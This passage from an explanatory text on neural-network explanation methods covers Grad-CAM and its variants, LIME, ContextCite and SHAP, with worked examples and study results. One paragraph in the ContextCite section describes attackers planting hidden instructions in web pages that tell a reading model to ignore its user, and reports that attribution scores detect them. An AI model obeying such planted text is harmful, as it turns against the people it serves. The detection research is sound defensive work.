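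The Grad-CAM paper has weaker evidence on trust. In its study, 54 crowd workers compared two networks by looking at a heatmap from each, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the more accurate network as more reliable by 1.27 points when they saw Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation image. With guided backpropagation alone, the rating was already 1.00. Moreover, the workers judged which network was better overall, which is easier than deciding whether to follow a particular prediction.

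### Coarse grids and misleading averages

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer typically has a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 or 16 pixels wide, and any finer detail in the heatmap comes from enlarging the grid to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed bicycles, probably because the frames were too thin for the grid. In other images the maps covered people's faces but not their clothes. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of a dermatologist who needs to examine the edge of a mole, for whom a heatmap that highlights the whole mole is useless.

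Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but their filters respond to edges and textures, which many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became worse at locating objects as they moved to earlier layers. Since the heatmap depends on the layer, a reader needs to know which layer it came from.

A more serious problem comes from the averaging in step 3. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that the averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. In the 2-by-2 example, suppose the network ends in one fully connected layer, which can give the same pattern a different weight in each cell. The derivatives could be [−1, 1; 1, 1] for the first map and [−3, −3; −3, 5] for the second. Their averages are still 0.5 and −1, so Grad-CAM highlights the top left and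 leaves out the bottom right. But the top left contributed 4 × (−1) = −4 to the score and was the only cell that lowered it, while the bottom right contributed 2 × 5 = 10 and was the only cell that raised it.

HiResCAM, their alternative, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own derivative:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j).

This is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In the example it gives [−4, 0; 0, 10], which sums to the score of 6 (ignoring any constant term). Draelos and Carin prove that the map sums to the score in this way for every network with one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, because the products in the formula are the terms the network adds to compute the score. For networks with several fully connected layers, neither method has this guarantee. For networks with Zhou's ending, which include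 the popular ResNet and DenseNet families, the problem does not arise because all three methods give the same map.

People may well prefer Grad-CAM's heatmaps to the more faithful ones from HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers unlabelled pairs of heatmaps from the two methods for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap can't show whether an explanation is correct, since a network may recognise trains by their tracks. In chest scans, they found cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw the Grad-CAM map might reject a sound prediction.

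Grad-CAM also has trouble when an image contains several objects of the same class. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports that gradient-based maps often cover only some of them. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, averaged over all its cells, so evidence confined to a few cells can get lost.

### What the variants repair

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods. Most of the methods keep the weighted sum but obtain the weights differently. The table shows some of the main ones.

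| Variant | What it changes | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Emphasises positive derivatives, to cover several objects | Still depends on gradients at the last layer |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | Adds up scores along a path from a baseline, to reduce saturation | Choice of baseline and path; more computation |
| Score-CAM | Masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as the weight | May need a separate run of the network for each map |
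| Ablation-CAM | Removes feature maps and measures the change in the score | Many runs of the network |
| LayerCAM | Weights each cell by its own positive derivative, so that earlier layers become usable | Finer maps can contain more noise |
| Finer-CAM | Explains the gap between the class score and that of a similar class | Choice of the similar class |

An ordinary map for one species of bird highlights features that it shares with related species, whereas Finer-CAM highlights the features that distinguish it from them. Contrastive attribution does much the same for language models.

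The best variant is hard to identify, partly because Average Drop, a common measure, is poor. It keeps only the highlighted part of an image and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map highlighting the entire image gets a perfect score. They built a test with known answers by placing coloured shapes on busy cartoon backgrounds, using the same backgrounds for every class so that only the shape distinguished them. Of the measures they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the correct maps.

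Recent variants try to combine the spatial detail of early layers with the semantic information of late ones. RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, multiplies maps from different layers, so that a late map suppresses noise in an early one. It outperformed existing methods, though on a measure they designed themselves. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also combines layers and, like HiResCAM, keeps a separate weight for each location. It reports better localisation of small targets, which is useful for finding objects but, by Draelos and Carin's argument, doesn't establish that the maps are faithful.

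### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. The standard design adds a class token that collects information from the patches, and the network makes its prediction from this token.

*Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) shows a typical adaptation. It treats position k in each token's list of numbers as if it were feature map k, so with N patches the weight is

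αₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢ ∂y/∂A(i, k),

and patch i scores ReLU(Σₖ αₖ A(i, k)). The scores go back into the original grid of patches, and software enlarges them as before.

A Grad-CAM map depends heavily on which layer of the network the numbers A in the formula come from. The pneumonia study takes them from the last block. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a standard vision transformer, maps from the last block can be nearly blank. Only the class token goes on to the classifier, so changing a patch token at that stage no longer affects the score. Maps from the middle layers often looked more sensible. Wall and colleagues also varied the layer, the type of internal signal and the way of averaging gradients for a single photograph of a terrier. Some maps covered the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. They count well over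 100 plausible "Grad-CAM" maps for this one network.

Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers rarely say how they adapted it. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative this way, and only 26 justified the adaptation or relied on earlier work that specified one. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. A researcher or vendor can choose the most convincing of the many available maps, perhaps unintentionally, without readers being able to tell.

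Some vision transformers average their patch tokens instead of using a class token. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the original CAM formula works on these models without retraining. The formula divides the score exactly among the final tokens. But attention mixes information between tokens in every layer, so a token's share of the score may partly reflect what was in other patches.

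### Anticipating crashes from dashcam video

Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, applied Grad-CAM to a network that estimates from dashcam video whether a crash is about to happen. A convolutional network processes each frame, and a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier frames, turns the results into a probability. The researchers used 1,500 five-second clips with a crash and 3,000 without, and kept 900 for testing. The network reached an average precision of 94 percent and predicted crashes an average of 4.57 seconds in advance.

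That is remarkably early for five-second clips. The network may have recognised a developing crash or some other difference between the two sets of clips, and a heatmap should help determine which.

Karim and colleagues describe the maps for one clip. In the first frame the heat was scattered. The predicted probability of a crash passed 0.5 at frame 7, about three seconds before the collision, and by frame 10 the heat had gathered on two cars near the camera. The collision began at frame 38 between two other cars, further away, and part of the heat moved towards them only then. One of the nearer cars was caught up in the crash and the other avoided it. Karim and colleagues take this as a sign that the network picks out the vehicles that an accident will involve or affect. But a network that simply responded to nearby cars could produce a similar map.

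They then compared the heatmaps more systematically with human gaze. Twelve volunteers watched 100 of the clips, half of which showed a crash, and imagined they were driving while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The main measure, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales each heatmap to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places where people looked. A score of 0 means no relation between the heatmap and gaze.

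| Method | Clips with a crash | Clips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, a variant with slightly different weights, explain the network best. But agreement with human gaze measures how plausible a map is to people. Grad-CAM++ highlighted many regions that they considered irrelevant to the accident, but the network may have used those regions. They also argue that the scores understate the quality of the maps, because people can look at only one spot at a time and may miss a hazard. If disagreement can be blamed on the drivers while agreement still counts in the map's favour, the comparison could hardly have produced evidence against the network.

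The maps also leave out part of what the network used. Each map comes from the gradient with respect to the current frame, but the prediction also depends on earlier frames through the recurrent network's memory. If a car's sudden swerve half a second ago triggered the alarm, the heatmap may not show it.

Karim and colleagues write that the maps help users trust the network. They recorded where the volunteers looked, but did not measure whether seeing a heatmap would make a driver trust the alarm or act on it.

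## Perturbation methods: occlusion and LIME

Perturbation methods only require changing the input and running the model again. Unlike gradient methods and Grad-CAM, they therefore work on a vendor's closed system or on a model without useful gradients, such as a decision tree. They can take a lot of computing time, because explaining one prediction can require a few dozen to several thousand runs of the model.

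### Occlusion

The simplest of these methods, occlusion, covers one part of the input, reruns the model and records the drop in the output:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with feature i at its baseline value).

For a photograph, software typically slides a grey square across the image and draws the drop in the model's score at each position as a heatmap. A square 32 pixels wide, moved 16 pixels at a time over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, has 169 positions, so the heatmap takes 170 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered image. The equivalent for text is the leave-one-out test, which deletes one word or sentence at a time.

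Occlusion is easy to explain because each score is the result of an experiment on the model. It also works in some cases of saturation. For example, the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, but occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives the input its full score of 1.

On the flood alarm, however, both sensors score 0, because removing either one changes nothing.

Real models behave like this too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained two kinds of readable classifier, logistic regressions and decision trees, to use at most ten words of any product review. They therefore knew which words mattered and could count how many of them an explanation recovered. A procedure that removed words one after another, starting with the most influential, did about as well as a gradient-based method on the logistic regressions. It did much worse on the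 decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. Their own method, LIME, recovered more than 90 percent of the words for both kinds. (The test checks only whether the right words appear in the explanation, not whether their scores are right.)

One remedy is to remove several parts at once, since the flood alarm stops when both sensors are off. But an image with 20 regions has more than a million combinations of regions to remove, so a method has to sample them.

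### The LIME algorithm

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes random groups of parts and fits a simple model to the results. It has six steps:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can read. For text, these are words. For an image, they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Switch off a random selection of the parts, by deleting words or turning superpixels grey. Record the sample as a list z′, with a 1 for every part still present and a 0 for every part removed.
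3. Rebuild the altered input z and run the model on it to get f(z).
4. Give the sample a weight, which is larger the closer z is to the original input x.
5. After many samples, fit a weighted linear model that predicts f(z) from z′ and uses no more than K parts.
6. Report the coefficients of this linear model, the surrogate, as the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem. Among a set G of readable models, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

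L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the samples. The squared term is the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, and πₓ(z) is the sample's weight, so gaps near the original input count more. The weight is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. In the standard version it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

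In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

LIME has proved useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism and got 94 percent of the test messages right. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. When they tried the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3 percent. (The paper's better-known example, a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, has the same kind of fault.)

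### What counts as near

The flood alarm has only two parts, so LIME can try all four combinations instead of sampling them. The table shows the alarm's output for each combination, followed by the outputs of two surrogates that differ only in how they weight the combinations.

| Sensors on | Alarm | Surrogate with equal weights | Weight by closeness | Surrogate with weights by closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
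| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.07 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, a sensor's coefficient is the alarm's average output when the sensor is on minus its average output when the sensor is off. For the first sensor, these averages are 1 and 0.5, because the second sensor is on in half of the cases where the first is off. The first sensor therefore scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does the second.

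With the other weights, the sensors are still interchangeable, so they share a coefficient w. If b is the intercept, the fit minimises

(1 − b − 2w)² + 2 × 0.5 × (1 − b − w)² + 0.1 × b².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2.1b + 3w = 2 and 3b + 5w = 3, so b ≈ 0.67 and each sensor now scores w = 0.2. With both sensors off, the surrogate outputs the intercept b, about 0.67, although the real alarm is silent.

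The user's choice of "near" changed the scores between the two calculations, while the alarm, readings and baseline stayed the same. Other choices can change the scores further. If the last case has weight ε and the other weights stay as they are, each sensor scores 3ε/(1 + 5ε). That is 0.5 for ε = 1 and about 0.03 for ε = 0.01, and it approaches 0, the occlusion score, as ε shrinks. The scores need not satisfy completeness either, since 0.2 and 0.2 do not add up to the rise of 1.

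The kernels people use in practice differ far more than the two in the table. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) gives the weight of an image with m regions switched off as exp(−m/σ²), with σ = 0.25 as the default. With half of 20 regions off, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) uses a text version of LIME that measures distance differently and gives a document with half its sentences missing a weight of about 0.5. Someone who accepts the software's defaults is unlikely to know which of these neighbourhoods an explanation describes.

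KernelSHAP is LIME with particular weights and no penalty. Tan, Tian and Li show that SmoothGrad is also a local linear fit, but it adds random noise to the pixels instead of switching regions off.

### Regions and altered inputs

LIME can only score the parts it is given. For a photograph, a segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels before the model runs on any samples, so their borders reflect how the image looks and not what the model uses. If one superpixel contains a dog's ear and a piece of the sofa behind it, both get the same score. Smaller superpixels would separate them, but LIME would then have more coefficients to estimate, and removing any one superpixel would change the model's output less.

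Some patterns don't belong to any region of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". Every part of such a picture is sepia, so no selection of superpixels can explain the label.

Text involves a similar choice between words and sentences. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language models and found that scores for single words predicted the effects of removals less accurately than scores for sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

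Another weakness is that the altered inputs may resemble nothing in the training data. The model's output for a photograph covered in grey patches may therefore mean little, as with the points on the path of integrated gradients. LIME's samples are also not very near the original. Tan, Tian and Li found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a typical sample lay about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-black image would. They also found that the explanation changes depending on whether the replacement is black, blurred or the average colour of the region, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline. Removing sentences from a text can also change the meaning of those that remain. If a sentence about Charlie is removed, a later "he" may now refer to John.

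For tables of numbers, LIME first sorts each column into ranges and then draws a random value from within a range. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that this makes the explanation more random.

### Repeated runs and poor fit

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test on breast cancer data in which LIME explained one prediction of a 500-tree random forest 100 times. Each run drew 1,000 samples and listed the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently.

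More samples don't necessarily solve the problem. For one photograph, Tan, Tian and Li ran LIME twice with 16,384 samples each. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4, measured as the number of features they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. If each explanation had listed five regions, they would have shared at most two.

They trace this to the weights. With 20 regions, the chance that a random sample has no more than one region switched off is about 2 in 100,000, so a set of 16,384 samples contains, on average, a third of one such sample. All the others have weights close to zero, so the data hardly constrain the fit. The version of LIME that they study also has a penalty that shrinks coefficients. With so little constraint from the data, the penalty pushes the scores close to zero, and their order depends largely on chance.

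Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Fix the random seed.** The software then prints the same explanation every time, but a different seed would still have given a different one.
- **Repeat and compare.** *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) counts an explanation as stable if repeated calls give statistically equal results. Anyone can check this by running LIME again, at a multiple of the cost.
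- **Use real cases.** One can fit the surrogate to training examples similar to the input. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), this is stable but may approximate the model badly where there are few training examples.
- **Sample nearby.** Tan, Tian and Li drop the weights and switch each region on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), so that samples near the original become common. The result converges to the same explanation as LIME, with far fewer samples.

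The last repair is the most convincing because it deals with the cause. But at σ = 0.25 the probability is so close to 1 that, with 20 regions, fewer than one sample in 400,000 would differ from the original photograph. A stable answer about such a small neighbourhood is of little use, so the user still has to choose a sensible width. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that LIME spends most of its time running the model, and that reducing the number of runs to save time makes repeated explanations less consistent.

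Because of this instability, two officials who ask why the model flagged the same person could receive different reasons, even though neither the model nor the case has changed. *OptiLIME* notes that practitioners are often unaware of the problem.

A stable explanation can also describe the model badly. A common check is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. For the photograph that Tan, Tian and Li examined, LIME's R² was close to 0. In the flood alarm it is 0.67 with equal weights but only 0.30 with weights by closeness, so focusing on nearby cases made the fit worse. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. This takes almost no extra computation, since the samples already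 exist, and an official who sees only the coefficients cannot tell when the surrogate barely resembles the model.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its context

People often give a language model documents to work from, such as search results or a case file. These documents are its context. The remove-and-fit procedure can estimate which passages led to a given answer, and ContextCite does so in five steps:

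1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove each sentence with probability 1/2. Repeat this to get, for example, 32 shortened contexts.
3. For each one, compute the probability p that the model would write exactly the original answer.
4. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but this quantity can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model with Lasso. The coefficient of each sentence is its score.

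Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel, meaning that every shortened context counts equally. This corresponds to the equal-weights column for the flood alarm, where each sensor scored 0.5. Two sentences that state the same fact should therefore both get some credit, whereas leave-one-out gives them none. But each sentence's credit shrinks quickly as more sentences repeat the fact. If five sentences each suffice to produce the answer, any one of them matters only when the other four are missing. This happens in one context out of 16, so each scores 1/16 (before the conversion in step 4), and together the five account for less than a third of the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many passages contain the same information.

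With 32 shortened contexts, ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but the runs can happen in parallel and be reused to attribute any single statement in the answer. Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence, or about 166 on average for the encyclopedia articles in one of the test sets. ContextCite can use fewer because most statements depend on only a few sentences. If k sentences out of d matter, theory suggests that the number of runs need only grow in proportion to k × log d.

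The scores predict the effects of removing text quite accurately. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested three language models on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. They removed random sets of passages and predicted the effects by adding up the scores. For ContextCite, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.77 and 0.97. They point out that this measure favours ContextCite, which fits its surrogate to random removals of the same kind. That is a fair objection when ranking methods, but the scores are also meant to predict the effects of removals.

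Perturbation methods show promise for detecting hidden instructions, such as a sentence that an attacker plants in a web page to tell any model reading it to ignore the user. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 91 successful attacks of one type on the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the planted text received the highest score in 90 of them. On a smaller model, it scored highest in 90 percent of hand-written attacks and 85 percent of automatically generated ones, though these tests had only about 20 cases each.

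A low score is harder to interpret, because the passage may be irrelevant, or the model may have learned the fact in training, so that removing the passage changes nothing. Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the documents and compared the attributions before and after. The rankings of passages agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical, and the scores fell for ContextCite and two other methods. They also adapted four methods to detect whether a passage's content was in the model's training data. The best was correct 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

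They regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should score well whether or not the model needed it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention the effect but treat it as part of the definition, because their scores measure which passages caused the answer, and a passage the model could do without did not cause it. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different readers. Causal scores suit a developer who wants to know what a model relied on. An official who has to justify a decision needs the supporting passages, and may discard good evidence if it gets a low causal score.

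ContextCite may also find no source in the documents for a statement that follows from an earlier part of the model's answer. For example, if the model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first.

### Faster methods

Much of the later work aims to reduce the number of runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by using smaller models and by scoring larger blocks of text before their parts. The number of runs matters even more when a model works as an agent over many turns. *Tokengeist* (2026) found that each ContextCite attribution took 64 passes over the conversation, compared with one for an attention-based method.

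Averaging the attention weights that a model already computes gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces a method called AT2. Each of a transformer's attention heads has its own set of weights, and AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the effects of real removals. Learning takes 64,000 runs (2,000 examples with 32 removals each). After that, each attribution takes less than half the time of a single run, so AT2 needs less total computation than a 32-run ContextCite after about 2,000 answers. Its scores were about as accurate as those from fits with many removals.

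Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, present an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee that it estimates every leave-one-out effect in a prompt with an error of order ε. The number of evaluations it needs is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε and does not grow with the length of the prompt. The algorithm computes the first-order effect of each token exactly by backpropagation, estimates the higher-order terms from random directions, and directly tests the few tokens whose estimates look unreliable. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and measurements on a language model with about a billion parameters were consistent with this assumption.

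AT2 and this algorithm both need access to the model's internals, so they lose the main advantage of perturbation methods. For closed models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) returns to a method close to the original LIME, with weights for closeness and a Lasso fit. It uses up to 1,000 altered prompts to explain the response to a prompt of roughly 15 to 24 sentences.

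Cheng and colleagues compared several of these methods on 3,279 questions about documents such as contracts, financial reports and medical trials. Their models were classifiers built from language models. These classifiers choose from a fixed set of answers and don't write any text. The table gives the percentage of questions for which human annotators had marked the top-scoring passage as evidence. Jeff-1.1-Large is Google's open model Gemma 4 31B with extra training for this kind of classification.

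| Method | Runs per question | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| AT2 | 1 | 54.9 | 41.5 |
| Leave-one-out | about 38 | 78.4 | 62.9 |
| LIME | 33 | 78.9 | 66.2 |
| ContextCite | 129 | 86.4 | 79.2 |
| Jevidence | 1 | 90.3 | 88.9 |

ContextCite had four times as many samples as LIME, which may explain some of its lead. AT2 was probably at a disadvantage because it normally uses the attention from a written answer, and these models don't write one. Jevidence, the paper's own method, also combines attention weights, but takes them from several positions near the end of the prompt. It was trained on the leave-one-out scores of 44,747 other questions.

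The comparison measures agreement with people, not faithfulness. The difference matters for Jevidence because Cheng and colleagues say they want passages relevant to the question, whether or not those passages influenced the model. In one test they took 550 questions about financial reports and asked the model whether a proposed figure was correct, using the right figure, a wrong one or just the letter x. Jevidence picked out nearly the same evidence each time, while the accuracy of leave-one-out fell by 60 percent or more in some cases. Jevidence also often found the right passage when the model's decision was wrong. This helps someone searching a long report, but an official who took the highlighted passage as the model's reason could see sound evidence beside a bad decision and conclude that the decision was sound.

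## Shapley values and SHAP

LIME gave each flood sensor a score between 0 and 0.5, depending on which altered inputs counted as near. The Shapley value doesn't require a definition of nearness. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a rule for dividing what a group of people achieve together, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the rule to the features of a model. SHAP does require choosing what it means for a feature to be absent, and most disputes about the method are about that choice.

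### Averaging over every order

Suppose the members of a team join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the team's result improves when they join. The credit depends on the order, because someone who joins late may find the work already done. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order.

In the flood alarm, the players are the two sensors. Each sensor shows its baseline value until it joins, and then shows tonight's reading of 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 before anyone joins and 1 as soon as either sensor does. The first to join therefore gets 1 and the second gets 0. Each sensor joins first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 1/2.

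With the baseline (0, 1), the output stays at 1, so each sensor gets 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both of these baselines, but not for (0, 0.5). With that baseline, the output starts at 0.5 and whichever sensor joins first raises it to 1, so each gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 1/4. Integrated gradients gave 1/3 and 1/6 because the first sensor's reading moves twice as far as the second's.

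For n players, the rule is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the result it achieves alone. The bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one, and 1/3 for the pair.

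Shapley's rule has four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players and ∅ is the empty group. For attributions this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

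No other rule has all four properties. To see why, take a game in which the result is c if every member of some group T is present, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they split c equally and get c/|T| each. Every game is a sum of games like this one (plus a constant), so additivity determines the shares in every game. The flood alarm is the sum of three such games: 1 if the first sensor is present, 1 if the second is, and −1 if both are. Each sensor gets 1 from its own game and −1/2 from the shared one, for a total of 1/2.

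### From a prediction to a game

To use the rule, someone has to decide what a group of features "achieves" without the others. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee define it as the prediction one would expect from knowing only those features:

v(S) = E[F(z) | z_S = x_S].

Here x is the input to explain, z is a randomly drawn input, and E stands for the average. When no features are known, v(∅) is the model's average prediction, and when all of them are known, v(N) is the prediction F(x). SHAP scores therefore divide up the difference between F(x) and the average prediction, so the baseline is a whole population.

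For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where wᵢ is the coefficient. In the earlier example, the investor's capital in ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. If the average client has put in $80,000 and $2,000, the SHAP scores are $21,000 and −$10,000. The second investment will earn this investor money, but it gets a negative score because the average client has more of it.

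Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three older methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that only Shapley values give explanations of this form with three properties. The first is completeness. The second is that features missing from the original input score 0. The third, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group as before, its score doesn't fall. But the theorem takes the definition of v as given, so the scores still depend on which of several ways v uses to treat absent features.

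Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP values with how people assign credit. They asked 30 crowd workers to divide credit between two symptoms for a sickness score, which is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. When a patient has both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 points it adds if counted first and the 3 it removes if counted second. Another 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men with quiz scores of 5, 4 and 0, where the highest score determined the profit. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In both studies, the most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods.

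This is decent evidence that Shapley's rule matches intuitions about fair shares, though it concerns the plausibility of the scores and not their faithfulness. Fair shares can also mislead. The fever scores +1, but without it the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the positive score that curing the fever would lower the sickness score. A general impossibility theorem extends this kind of problem to integrated gradients.

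### Computing the scores

The formula requires a value for every group of features, and n features form 2ⁿ groups, which is 1,024 for 10 features and more than a billion for 30. Each value is also an average over many filled-in inputs, so exact computation for an arbitrary model quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, replaces the sum with a regression like LIME's. They proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit covers every group, has no penalty for complexity, and gives a group of k features out of n the weight

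(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. For the flood alarm, the intercept must be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1. Either sensor alone gives an output of 1, and these two cases have equal weight, so the best fit is 1/2 for each. LIME's surrogate had no such constraint.

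With 20 features, Kernel SHAP gives a group of one or 19 features a weight of 0.05 and a group of ten a weight of about one in a million. The small and large groups are the most informative because they show what a feature does almost alone and when nearly all the others are present. LIME's weights favour only the large groups.

KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of the groups, so its scores are estimates and can differ between runs. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, and it needed fewer runs of the model than an older method that samples random orders. It can still need many runs, and they used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits.

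TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but only for models made of decision trees. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes it as a later extension of SHAP to such models. It relies on two shortcuts. First, the scores are additive, so if a model adds up the outputs of 500 trees, its scores are the sums of the scores for each tree. Second, a tree tests only a few features to reach each of its final outputs, or leaves. If the tree is six levels deep, at most six features decide whether an input reaches a given leaf, and six features form only 64 groups, however many columns the table has. The algorithm organises the calculation so that its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

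The result is exact, and repeating the calculation gives the same scores. But the second shortcut works only if the values that stand in for absent features don't depend on columns outside the path to the leaf. TreeSHAP's speed therefore depends on a particular definition of "absent".

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A lender's model needs a value for income, so SHAP has to fill one in when it treats income as absent. Lundberg and Lee's definition preserves the correlations between features, so if an applicant's age is known to be 19, the missing income should come from other 19-year-olds. This is difficult to estimate when many features are known, because few past applicants match on all of them. KernelSHAP therefore treats the features as independent and draws the income from anyone in the data. A faster approximation inserts the average income, but it is exact only for linear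 models.

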